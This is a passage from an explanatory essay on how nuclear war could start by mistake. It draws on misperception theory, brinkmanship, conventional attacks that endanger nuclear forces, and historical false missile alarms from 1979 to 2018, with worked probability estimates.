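Leaders also tend to overestimate how centrally a rival's behaviour is controlled. In the late 1880s, the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were obeying instructions and took the other side's conduct to be official policy. In a nuclear crisis, a leader may likewise mistake a local commander's blunder for the start of a planned attack.

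A third error is to assume that one's own peaceful aims are obvious. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that only a country planning aggression had any reason to fear the new NATO treaty. By that reasoning, a frightened Soviet response would prove that Moscow was planning aggression. The same reasoning is more dangerous in a crisis. If Blue believes Red knows that Blue will not attack, Blue can explain a Red alert only as preparation for an attack.

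These are tendencies, drawn from historical cases and psychological experiments. Jervis warned against applying findings about individuals to whole governments without great care. He also thought historians judged leaders who guessed wrong too harshly, since the evidence available at the time often supported several readings. Churchill was right about Hitler, but he had not weighed each Nazi action with an open mind. Suspicion may even be the better policy if trusting an aggressor would do far more harm than a needless quarrel.

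Some mistakes make war less likely. Jervis observes that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. Van Evera argues more generally in *What Were They Thinking?* that a state may refrain from war because it does not know how insecure it is, though he thinks misperception more often raises the risk of war.

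### Spirals and appeasement

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two explanations of how such mistakes lead to war. MIT OpenCourseWare's summary, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, calls them the spiral model and the deterrence model.

In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival, hoping it will behave better. The rival becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The government decides it was too mild and punishes harder. A minor quarrel can end in war this way, and the remedy is conciliation.

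In the deterrence model, the government makes concessions in the hope of goodwill. The rival concludes that its threats have worked and demands more. When the government decides to resist, the rival does not believe its warnings and goes too far. Under this model, the government can prevent this by being firm from the start.

Each remedy does harm in the other situation. After 1918 many people in Britain thought that misunderstanding had helped cause the First World War, so British leaders were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. As Jervis puts it, their policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a Germany content with its position, but Hitler's Germany was not content. Jervis also argued that people who favoured conciliation or firmness in the Cold War disagreed mainly about what the Soviet Union wanted, though they often thought they disagreed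 about how international politics works.

A leader can begin to tell which model applies by asking four questions from the MIT OpenCourseWare notes. Does the rival want more than it admits? Are its demands legitimate? Is it strong enough to assume that any concession is a response to its threats? Would what it demands help it to take more later? These answers alone would not settle the matter, because the rival's view of itself also counts. An aggressor that knows its own aims will probably read a concession as weakness, but one that sincerely thinks it is the injured party may react to firmness much as a frightened state would.

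Most of the evidence a leader sees will fit both models, since greedy and frightened states both buy missiles. Jervis points out that only evidence that fits one model and not the other helps in choosing between them. A leader can seek such evidence by offering the rival a measure that would make it safer but not stronger, such as mutual inspection. A frightened state has good reason to accept, while a state planning an attack has something to hide. However, even a peaceful government may refuse in order to protect military secrets. Jervis also recommends dividing a large bargain into small exchanges, so that each side can see whether the other keeps its word before risking much. These methods take months or years, so a leader in a crisis may have to rely on what earlier efforts revealed.

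Some spirals would continue even if both sides read each other correctly. Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes distinguishes conflicts fueled by misperception from "tragic" ones that arise from competition for security. Better information can help with misperception, but it will not reassure a state whose missiles really are exposed. That state needs safer missiles or a less threatening rival.

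A leader who is still unsure can combine firmness with reassurance. Schelling noted that a threat of destruction deters only if it implies a promise not to attack an opponent who complies. For example, Red can refuse to give up the islands and still keep its bombers away from Blue's missile bases.

### Threats that leave something to chance

In brinkmanship, leaders deliberately create a danger of war. Schelling compared them to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him, but if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row.

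Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener does not have to choose war, because the outcome is partly out of anyone's control. A false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread manoeuvre could start a war. He called the result "inadvertent war", which also covers what other writers call accidental escalation.

If a confrontation carries a 1% risk of all-out war each week, the risk over ten weeks is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%. A state that counts war as a loss of 100 and giving way as a loss of 5 should give way once it expects the confrontation to last about six more weeks, because the risk of war over that time exceeds 5%. Its rival can make the same calculation, and the side that has less at stake or is less willing to take risks should give way first. But each has a reason to exaggerate its determination, and if both expect the other to give way soon,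 the danger lasts longer than either meant to accept.

Nobody can measure such risks in a real crisis. Schelling said that a government cannot simply announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure that events are under control, such as introducing a new weapon or widening the area of fighting. He thought Western troops in Europe deterred a Soviet invasion partly because any fighting there might grow into a general war.

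The risk can also arise when nobody is trying to exploit it. An alert ordered as a precaution still raises the risk of accidents, and the other side has to take that into account. Inadvertent war can therefore result from bargaining over something else. A peaceful ending does not show that the risk was small. Schelling compared the survivors to someone who has played Russian roulette once and would be foolish to conclude that the game is safe.

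Brinkmanship is much more dangerous when forces are vulnerable. It raises each side's estimate of the chance that the other will attack. If the threshold for striking first is 98%, that estimate can rise a long way before anyone is tempted to strike. If the threshold is 29%, pressure that a leader meant to create only a small shared risk may lead the rival to strike first. Backing down is even harder for a leader who made the threat in public and would face political consequences at home for retreating.

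### Does secure retaliation remove the temptation?

Many scholars think that nuclear weapons have largely solved the problem of the burglar. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the damage from a nuclear war is so obvious that it makes even ambitious leaders cautious, and that a small force able to survive an attack is enough to deter one. Jervis likewise thought that when both sides have second-strike capability, neither has an incentive to strike first or needs to match every weapon the other builds. In the terms used above, the threshold is then about 98%, so a leader would have to be almost certain of an attack before pre-emption made sense. This is the core of the theory of the nuclear revolution. No nuclear crisis has ended in a first strike, which is consistent with the theory but could also be due to luck.

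How secure the forces are depends on numbers and technology. Schelling considered a state that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, when each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state has 200 missiles, an enemy needs just over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. A first strike can therefore become less tempting as both arsenals grow, and more tempting after deep cuts.

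If missiles were accurate enough to have a 90% chance each of destroying their targets, about 780 would be enough against the force of 800. Jervis warned in 1978 that land-based missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads could bring back the incentive to strike first, since one missile might destroy several. Effective submarine hunting would weaken the other main source of security. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have since argued that accurate weapons and better sensors are making nuclear forces much easier to find and destroy than the theory of the nuclear revolution assumes.

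Their argument shows that a disarming strike may be more feasible than it used to be, but not that a sane leader would try one. A strike that destroyed 99% of 800 missiles would leave eight, enough to destroy several cities. The attacker would also have to trust a plan that nobody had tested in war. Waltz's point about caution still seems strong for large arsenals, but a state with a few dozen missiles has much less room for error.

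A state may feel pressure to strike first even without proof that its rival could disarm it. If Red's admirals wrongly believe that Blue can track all their submarines, Red may act as though its threshold were 29%. Blue, knowing that it has no such ability, assumes Red's threshold is 98% and sees no harm in applying more pressure. The armies of 1914 hurried because they were wrong about the advantage of attacking. A secure arsenal therefore calms a crisis only if its owner knows that it is secure and the rival knows that the owner knows this.

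Schelling concluded that a state with no intention of striking first should usually want its enemy's retaliatory forces to be safe. He accepted that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviet Union found one first, but suggested that Americans might hope none existed. He did not take the safety of America's own forces for granted, and referred doubtful readers to Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*.

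Brinkmanship would continue even if arsenals were perfectly safe. Jervis notes that under mutual deterrence, security depends on each side believing that the other would run a high risk of destruction to protect its vital interests. Leaders who are sure that a first strike would be madness may still take steps that could start a war by accident, to show that they will not give way.

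## How can a conventional war threaten nuclear forces by mistake?

In a conventional war, aircraft bomb radars, warships hunt submarines and missiles hit command posts for ordinary military reasons, but some of those targets also protect or control the enemy's nuclear weapons. Posen warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) that such operations could push American and Soviet leaders towards decisions they did not intend or want. He developed the theory in his book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), where he presented nuclear escalation as something that naturally accompanies conventional war.

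### From an air raid to a nuclear alert

Suppose Red and Blue are fighting with conventional weapons only. Blue wants its bombers to reach Red's airfields, so it destroys the radars and anti-aircraft missiles along the route. Those radars would also have warned Red of nuclear bombers, which could now use the gap in Red's defenses. Meanwhile, Blue's navy sinks Red's submarines to protect its own supply ships, and one of the submarines turns out to carry nuclear missiles.

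Red now has fewer nuclear weapons and is less able to see an attack coming. Its leaders cannot tell whether these losses are a side effect of the war or the first stage of a plan to disarm them, because the damage would look much the same in either case. If Blue does plan to disarm them, they will lose more weapons by waiting. They may scatter their missiles, let commanders fire on their own authority, threaten to use nuclear weapons or fire a few of them. Johnson (2021) points out in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* that Blue may take such a reaction for unprovoked hostility, because it does not realise that its own operations caused it.

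Some invented numbers show how suspicion can build. Suppose Red starts with a 5% belief that Blue means to disarm it, and that each loss of a radar or submarine is one and a half times as likely if Blue has such a plan as it is in an ordinary war. One loss raises the belief only to about 7%. Six losses, treated as separate pieces of evidence, raise it to about 37%. But if one ordinary campaign would have caused all six, the later losses provide almost no further evidence, and the belief should stay near 7%. A frightened staff counting losses as they come in could easily treat them as separate evidence by mistake.

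Posen traces the danger to three causes. Armed forces prefer to attack, and they resist civilians who try to hold them back. The security dilemma makes defensive operations look offensive. The confusion and missing information that come with any fighting, known as the fog of war, may keep leaders from knowing what their own forces are doing, let alone the enemy's.

### NATO's northern flank

All three causes were present in Posen's best-known case, a possible war in the seas off northern Norway. The Soviet Union kept more than half of its missile submarines at bases on the nearby Kola Peninsula. NATO had a defensive reason to fight there. As *NATO's Northern Flank* (1989) explains, control of the Norwegian Sea and of airfields in Norway and Iceland could have let Soviet submarines and aircraft cut the supply lines to Europe, which might have won the Soviet Union the war.

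In the 1980s the US Navy planned to meet this threat by sending its attack submarines north to hunt Soviet submarines near their bases. The plan also suited the Navy because it wanted a more active part in NATO plans that were mainly about armies and air forces, according to *Pathways to Disaster* (van Hooft, Ellison and Sweijs, 2023), a study of the risks in the Ukraine war. Underwater, a crew often cannot tell an attack submarine from one that carries nuclear missiles. Even if the Americans sank only attack submarines, they would destroy the escorts protecting the missile submarines.

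The Soviet fear would have been partly justified. The operation began as protection for convoys, but by 1986 the Navy was saying openly that it would also deliberately go after Soviet missile submarines, to weaken the Soviet position and help end the war.

Posen compared this offensive approach with a defensive one, in which NATO would stop Soviet submarines at a barrier further south as they headed for the Atlantic. He thought the defensive approach carried much less risk of escalation. The war never happened, so his argument is based on an analysis of the forces and plans of the time, and nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have reacted.

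### Entanglement

Nuclear and conventional forces have since become harder to separate. Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, sensors or command systems, so that an attack on one may damage the other. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives many examples. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry nuclear or conventional warheads. American early-warning satellites would detect a nuclear attack, but they also alert defences against conventional missiles. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space.

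Conventional weapons can now threaten satellites and also radars far from any likely battlefield. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes three ways attacks on these systems could lead to nuclear war.

The first way is through crisis instability, the fear of being disarmed that Posen described. In a war with Russia, the United States might bomb early-warning radars to stop Russia from targeting American satellites. Moscow could conclude that a strike on its nuclear forces was imminent. If the United States destroyed Russia's early-warning satellites instead, Acton and colleagues think Moscow might start preparing to launch its long-range missiles, so that it could fire at very short notice if its radars then failed or detected an attack.

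Another route, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning", can affect a country whose own arsenal is safe. For example, China might destroy American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past the defences of US bases in Asia. Washington might read this as an attempt to blind it before a nuclear attack.

Acton's last route to escalation, the damage-limitation window, arises before a nuclear war has begun. American plans for such a war include destroying enemy missiles before they can be fired, and finding mobile missiles requires good satellites and communications. As these are lost, officials may feel that they must act soon or give up the option. Acton later added a preface clarifying that he does not think such a strike would succeed against Russia or China. He worries that leaders may be reluctant to abandon the plan, partly because they may not understand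 how badly it would work, and could rush to seize an advantage that does not exist, as the armies of 1914 did.

Cyber operations add to the confusion, because a government that finds foreign code in its command system may not know whether it is meant to spy or to destroy. Lost equipment also matters more than it once did because, according to Acton (2019) in *For Better or for Worse*, cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American nuclear command system with fewer backups.

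In 2018 the United States threatened that it might retaliate with nuclear weapons for conventional attacks on this system. Opponents at least learned where a threshold lay, but Acton considers the threat disproportionate and thinks they may dismiss it as bluster.

### Would China use nuclear weapons first?

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, argues that a conventional war with the United States could severely strain this promise. The fighting might give Chinese leaders reasonable grounds to fear for their arsenal, and limited nuclear use might then seem the least bad choice.

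Her 2018 essay for general readers, republished by Majalla as *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, applies the argument to a war over Taiwan. The US Navy would almost certainly hunt the Chinese attack submarines blockading the island. Those submarines shared shore transmitters with China's four nuclear missile submarines and protected them at sea. Bombing the transmitters would cut Beijing off from both kinds, and mistakenly sinking two missile submarines would destroy half of China's sea-based nuclear force. On land, American aircraft would attack the conventional missiles aimed at Taiwan. Many of these belonged to the same bases as nuclear missiles, and some looked identical to them from the air.

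Talmadge suggests that China might then fire first to shock Washington into stopping its campaign. It might destroy the air bases that most threatened its arsenal, or explode a weapon at sea or over empty land. Schelling's account of pre-emption does not explain such a strike, because China could not hope to disarm the United States, so firing first would hardly reduce the damage it suffered in a full nuclear war.

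Her own findings are more reassuring about China's intercontinental missiles, which are far inland. Leveringhaus (2017), in *Article Review 85*, quotes her judgement that even the most intense American conventional operations were "unlikely to pose a direct physical threat" to them. Much of the risk therefore depends on whether Chinese leaders would believe during a war that these missiles were safe. Leveringhaus considers this the weakest part of the argument because its evidence comes from strategists and former officers, not the leaders who would decide.

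Talmadge's main precedent is the 1969 Sino-Soviet border conflict. Chinese leaders became convinced three times that a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent, and they put their own small nuclear force on alert. Moscow had made threats it did not mean to carry out. Leveringhaus calls the example controversial because researchers have not fully explored either side's archives and China was then in the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution.

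Other evidence suggests that China would hold back. In *Dangerous Confidence?*, Cunningham and Fravel (2019) drew on Chinese-language sources and interviews with strategists, and found widespread doubt that anyone could control a nuclear war once it began. Leaders who share this doubt have little reason to try a limited strike. However, Acton and colleagues point out that Chinese and Russian experts do not generally regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk, which makes such escalation more likely. Leaders who do not expect unintended damage to nuclear forces take fewer precautions in peacetime, and in a war they are quicker to assume that such damage was deliberate.

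China's forces have also changed since Talmadge wrote. China has built more than 300 missile silos, and the Pentagon puts its stockpile at over 600 warheads, so losing two submarines would matter less. But its radars and satellites may have become more important. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a 2025 Pentagon assessment that China uses them to make launch on warning possible. Acton warned in 2019 that under such a policy, an American attack on the sensors could make Beijing fear that it must launch its missiles or lose them.

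The Pentagon acknowledged part of the problem in its 2019 report on Chinese military power, where it warned that attacks on command centres for China's conventional missiles could unintentionally damage nuclear command and "generate nuclear use-or-lose pressures". In *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, Panda and Acton note that the Pentagon attributed these attacks only to an "adversary", though it plainly meant the United States. Congress then asked the Pentagon how it was reducing such risks. Panda and Acton complain that its answer focused on enemies who might underestimate American resolve and neglected those who might overestimate how ambitious American aims were.

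### Why governments keep their forces mixed

Mixing conventional and nuclear forces has advantages, though separating them would seem the obvious remedy. If the United States cannot attack China's conventional missiles without endangering its nuclear ones, it may decide not to fight. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* calls this "deterrence through entanglement". Mixing also makes a country harder to disarm if its enemy does not know which missiles are nuclear. Talmadge accepts in her Majalla essay that the fear of escalation may make war less likely, but she argues that it makes any war that breaks out far more dangerous. Washington may also see a benefit if China expects to lose its nuclear arsenal in a war.

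Separation would also cost money, which Acton and colleagues consider a significant obstacle for Russia. In China, it would mean reorganising the military branch that operates the land-based missiles.

An attacker could instead choose its targets more carefully. Some analysts propose that the United States fight China with a distant naval blockade, or only off China's coast, without striking the mainland. Talmadge doubts that a president would hold back while missiles from the mainland were killing American troops, or that allies within range of those missiles would agree to such restraint.

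NATO has few forces in the Baltic states and would need time to send more, so the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to delay a Russian advance. Acton notes that a larger permanent force would reduce the need for those strikes, although Russia would certainly find it provocative.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones reportedly attacked two Russian early-warning radar stations, one near Armavir in the south and the other near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Satellite photographs showed damage at Armavir. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, but American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10 of those. The targets included Tu-95 bombers,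 which can carry nuclear missiles but had been firing conventional ones at Ukrainian cities.

Although Ukraine attacked the bombers knowingly, the raid still tests a central part of Posen's theory, which is how a state reacts when a conventional war damages its nuclear forces. Russia's published doctrine allows nuclear use in response to an attack on critical military sites that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. A year before the radar attacks, van Hooft and colleagues had warned that the war was making Russia more likely to face a choice between using its nuclear weapons and losing them. Yet Russia did not use nuclear weapons after the radar attacks or the bomber raid, and it responded to the raid by firing more missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities.

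Neither of the two Ukrainian operations led to nuclear use, which is good evidence against the idea that any damage to nuclear forces or warning systems will quickly bring a nuclear response. The Atlantic Council makes a similar point about earlier wars, in which the United States and others struck weapons that could carry nuclear warheads without starting a nuclear war. The Ukrainian operations are much weaker evidence against a small risk. The chance of avoiding nuclear use both times would have been only 25% if each operation had carried a 50% risk, but about 90% if each had carried a 5% risk.

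The attacks also lacked much of what makes Posen's scenario dangerous. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed the raids with a disarming strike. Its motive for hitting the bombers was obvious. The damage was partial. Van Hooft and colleagues cite an estimate that Russia had about 1,588 strategic warheads deployed, perhaps 200 of them at bomber bases, so losing every bomber would have left nearly 1,400 on submarines and land-based missiles. The Armavir radar faces south, while American land-based missiles would come over the Arctic.

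The radar attacks fit the theory better because their purpose was less clear. American officials said the stations had played no part in the war against Ukraine, but Ukrainian officials disputed this. Washington told Kyiv it was worried about the attacks. After the bomber raid, Keith Kellogg, President Trump's envoy for Ukraine, said that attacking part of Russia's nuclear forces raised the risk because nobody could know how Moscow would respond. The White House said Trump had not known of the operation in advance.

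Russia therefore had little reason to think that a nuclear rival was trying to disarm it. If American aircraft had destroyed the same radars and bombers during a war with NATO, while Russian commanders were losing contact with their submarines, Russia would have had to take that possibility seriously. India's strikes on Pakistani air bases in May 2025 are a closer test because both countries have nuclear weapons.

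## How should leaders read a warning that may be false?

Even in peacetime, test software, a faulty chip, sunlight on clouds, a research rocket and a misunderstood drill have all produced false reports of missile attacks. A leader who receives a warning has a few minutes to judge whether it is true, and the right judgment depends partly on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm.

### Satellites and radar

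Warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engine soon after launch, and radars on the ground then track the missile. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated a series of false alarms, explains why the United States uses both. Natural events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a rocket's heat to a satellite, and a less sensitive satellite might miss a real launch.

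Radars make different mistakes from satellites' heat sensors. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the US west coast misidentified an old rocket falling out of orbit as a missile fired from a submarine. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. He later said he had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The same event will rarely cause false alarms on a heat sensor and a radar at the same moment, so operators can check one against the other. The check takes time, because radars detect land-based missiles several minutes after satellites do.

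Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and at other command posts assess alarms in stages. Duty officers hold a "missile display conference" about anything suspicious. If the threat looks possible, senior commanders join a "threat assessment conference". The president joins only at the last stage, a "missile attack conference". In 1979 there were 78 display conferences about possible threats to North America and two threat assessment conferences. As of 1980 there had never been a missile attack conference.

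### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let *p* be the chance of an attack today, as judged before any alarm. Let *d* be the chance that the alarm sounds if there is an attack, and *f* the chance that it sounds if there is none. Once it has sounded, the chance that an attack is under way is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a warning system detects 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. On a calm day, when the prior chance of attack is one in a million, an alarm raises that chance to only about 0.1%, because a million such days would contain about one attack and a thousand false alarms. If a crisis has raised the prior chance to 1%, the same alarm raises it to about 91%.

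| Evidence | Calm day | Crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor sounds | 0.1% | 91% |
| A second, independent sensor also sounds | 47% | 99.99% |
| The second sensor works but stays silent | 0.005% | 32% |
| A second report merely repeats the first | 0.1% | 91% |

In the earlier example based on Schelling's householder, a leader with vulnerable forces did better to strike once the chance of attack passed 29%, while the threshold for a leader with secure forces was 98%. On a crisis day, one alarm is enough to raise the chance of attack above the first leader's threshold, even if the other sensor detects nothing, but the second leader should wait for confirmation.

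The weak point is the prior probability of an attack, which nobody can measure. A leader who sets it at 1% when the evidence supports only 0.1% will judge a single alarm 91% likely to be real, when the right figure is about 49%.

American procedures once took roughly into account how likely an attack was before any sensor reported one. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about Soviet intentions. Any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, political tension could therefore count as one of the two, and a false alarm from a single sensor could supply the other. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable its equipment, so in a crisis it was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign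 of attack.

### Reports that share a source

The second sensor's alarm raises the chance of attack on a calm day to 47% only if the two sensors go wrong for unrelated reasons. Suppose one false alarm in ten comes from a shared fault, such as a bad computer, that sets off both. Two alarms then mean only about a 0.9% chance of attack, because a shared fault is far more likely than a surprise attack on a calm day.

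The same reasoning applies to news. A thousand posts about a missile launch may all come from one video, in which case they are no more evidence than the video alone. Similarly, ten newspapers that quote the same unnamed official have only one source. Leaders can judge such reports better by finding out how many people saw something themselves, and whether any of them could have seen it independently of the others.

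A false alarm can also seem to be confirmed if one country's precautions lead its rival to raise its own alert. In 1980 reporters asked American officials whether such a chain reaction was possible. One would not rule it out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as America's, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified papers and press reports.

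### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

| Date | What people saw | Who judged it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass Soviet attack on American screens | NORAD | 8 minutes |
| 3 June 1980 | Two missiles, then 200, then other numbers | Duty officers and NORAD | Doubts at once; 32 minutes to end the alert conference |
| 26 September 1983 | A handful of American missiles on a Soviet screen | The Soviet duty officer | Minutes |
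| 25 January 1995 | One rocket rising off Norway | Russian commanders and President Yeltsin | Minutes |
| 13 January 2018 | A missile alert on phones and television in Hawaii | State officials | 3 minutes to start cancelling; 38 to correct it through the alert system |

In November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 incoming missiles. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. Newspapers blamed a technician for loading a training tape, which the Archive calls a distortion. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure.

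The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to declare confidence that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The screens at several command posts agreed because they were all showing the same simulation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that fairly calm relations with Moscow and the lack of missile reports from radar stations helped the officers doubt the warning.

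Accounts differ on how far the warning travelled. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. By his account, which he heard from Brzezinski, Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned that other sensors had detected nothing. But officials told reporters at the time that the warning had not seemed urgent enough to alert senior people.

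In June 1980 a 46-cent chip caused a false warning of a missile attack. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing zeros with 2s. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum from Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives the timings. Strategic Air Command sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines within two minutes of the first false figure. Its screen showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after that figure, and the Pentagon's screen showed 200 after twelve minutes.

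This time the displays disagreed, which revealed the fault. Officers told Hart and Goldwater that the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce, that different command posts had different figures, and that the screens fed directly by the sensors were empty. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the crews started their engines a second time.

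Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the false data correctly at each step. The GAO, Congress's auditor, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, since starting a bomber's engines is far short of launching a missile. But the officers made those correct judgments on calm days, when almost any alarm is false. Sagan argues that the same errors could have been more dangerous during a confrontation or a Soviet missile test.

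The repairs were mostly simple. NORAD stopped using the attack format for its test messages, added automatic error checks, and gave its own officers a display of what they were sending to others. It also built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Brown warned Carter that an unrelated fault might still cause another false alert. He was also determined that repeated false alarms not lead officers to ignore a real one.

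Odom drew a stronger conclusion. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that in 1979 he argued against plans to launch missiles on electronic warning, because the sensors were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on American silos was under way.

### How close were 1983 and 1995?

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellite system repeatedly reported American missile launches while Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at its control centre (UPI, 2019). Relations were bad. Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner that month, and the NATO exercise Able Archer was a few weeks away. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He had no proof, but he distrusted the new system and thought a real first strike would involve far more than the five missiles reported. The satellites had probably picked up sunlight reflected from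 high clouds.

Petrov's reasoning fits Bayes' rule. If only one attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, *d* falls from 95% to 1%, and the crisis-day figure falls from 91% to about 9%.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket off Norway that resembled an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments, and Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the radar crews had not received the notice. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

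Petrov could not launch anything, and Soviet radars would have detected no missiles. Barrett and colleagues class the incident as roughly equal to an American threat assessment conference that went no further. Many accounts nevertheless credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The case for this is that his superiors were expecting the worst from Washington, and a report of a confirmed attack would have given them only minutes to respond.

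They rate 1995 as more serious, and call it the only case they know of in which a warning led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. GCRI's *New Paper*, their institute's announcement of the study, goes further and cites the incident as an occasion when nuclear war came close. There are good reasons to doubt this, since the rocket soon proved to be heading away from Russia, it was alone, and the United States and Russia were on fairly good terms. The best-known evidence that Russia's leadership was alarmed is Yeltsin's own remark, which shows that the warning reached him but not that he was inclined to launch.

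Barrett and colleagues report that a Russian attack signal can rest on radar data alone, although officers then apply stricter criteria and track the target for longer. Radar did not confirm the 1983 satellite alarm. The 1995 alarm came from radar itself, so that safeguard was missing. On this evidence, the 1995 alarm went further up the chain of command, but Soviet leaders in 1983 would have been readier to believe that an attack was real.

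### Estimating the yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues tried to put a number on the danger of a war between the United States and Russia that begins with a false alarm. They call such a war inadvertent, though by RAND's definitions it would start with an accident. They borrowed a method that engineers use for nuclear power plants, which divides a disaster into steps and estimates each one. In simplified form,

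yearly rate of war = serious false alarms per year × chance that an alarm reaches the leader × chance that the leader launches.

They made this calculation separately for calm periods and crises and added the results. In a crisis they also counted minor alarms that nobody could explain before time ran out. Most of the inputs are uncertain, so they gave each one a range and had a computer draw 10,000 combinations.

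| Assumption | Average | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader might launch in calm times or in a crisis | 2% a year | 0.9% a year | 0.02% to 7% |
| A leader would launch only in a crisis | 1% a year | 0.3% a year | 0.001% to 5% |

The range of estimates matters more than the average, because over fifty years a yearly risk of 0.02% adds up to about 1%, while a yearly risk of 7% adds up to about 97%. The historical record does little to narrow that range, since the 37 years without such a war from 1975 to 2012 cast doubt only on estimates above about 8% a year.

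The least certain input is the chance that a leader would launch in response to a warning that may be false. No leader has done so, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one who had faced the choice. They used a formula that starts by treating every probability as equally likely and then adjusts for the record. With one past case and no launch, it gives an average launch probability of one in three for the next leader. That figure reflects how few cases there are and is almost no guide to how presidents would act. Ten such cases without a launch would lower it to about 8%.

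The evidence for the alarm rates is also weak. It comes from American data for 1977 to 1983, which Barrett and colleagues apply to Russia and to later decades because neither government has published anything better. The estimated rate of crises, one in fifty years, is based mainly on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Barrett and colleagues think that several of their inputs are probably too high, but that the model also leaves out many ways the system could fail. They advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges and trends than to any single figure.

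One of those trends is that crises account for about half of the risk in the first version of the model but less than 0.2% of the time. A day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary one. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to check an apparent launch, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If each country secretly took its missiles off alert half the time, it would fall to about 0.5%.

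Barrett's later RAND paper, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, goes beyond faulty sensors to cover other events a government could misread, such as a training exercise that looks like an attack or a provocation. These events are even harder to count because there is no record of every exercise that worried someone.

### Hawaii and the problem of correcting a warning in public

The false missile alarm in Hawaii in January 2018 came from a drill, not a sensor. The state's emergency agency ran the drill as one shift handed over to the next, without telling the officers beforehand. The FCC, the US communications regulator, found that the agency regularly left drills unannounced to make them realistic. One employee missed the words that identified the message as an exercise. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* reports that the employee believed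 the threat was real. At 8:07 a.m. phones across Hawaii showed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile that ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL".

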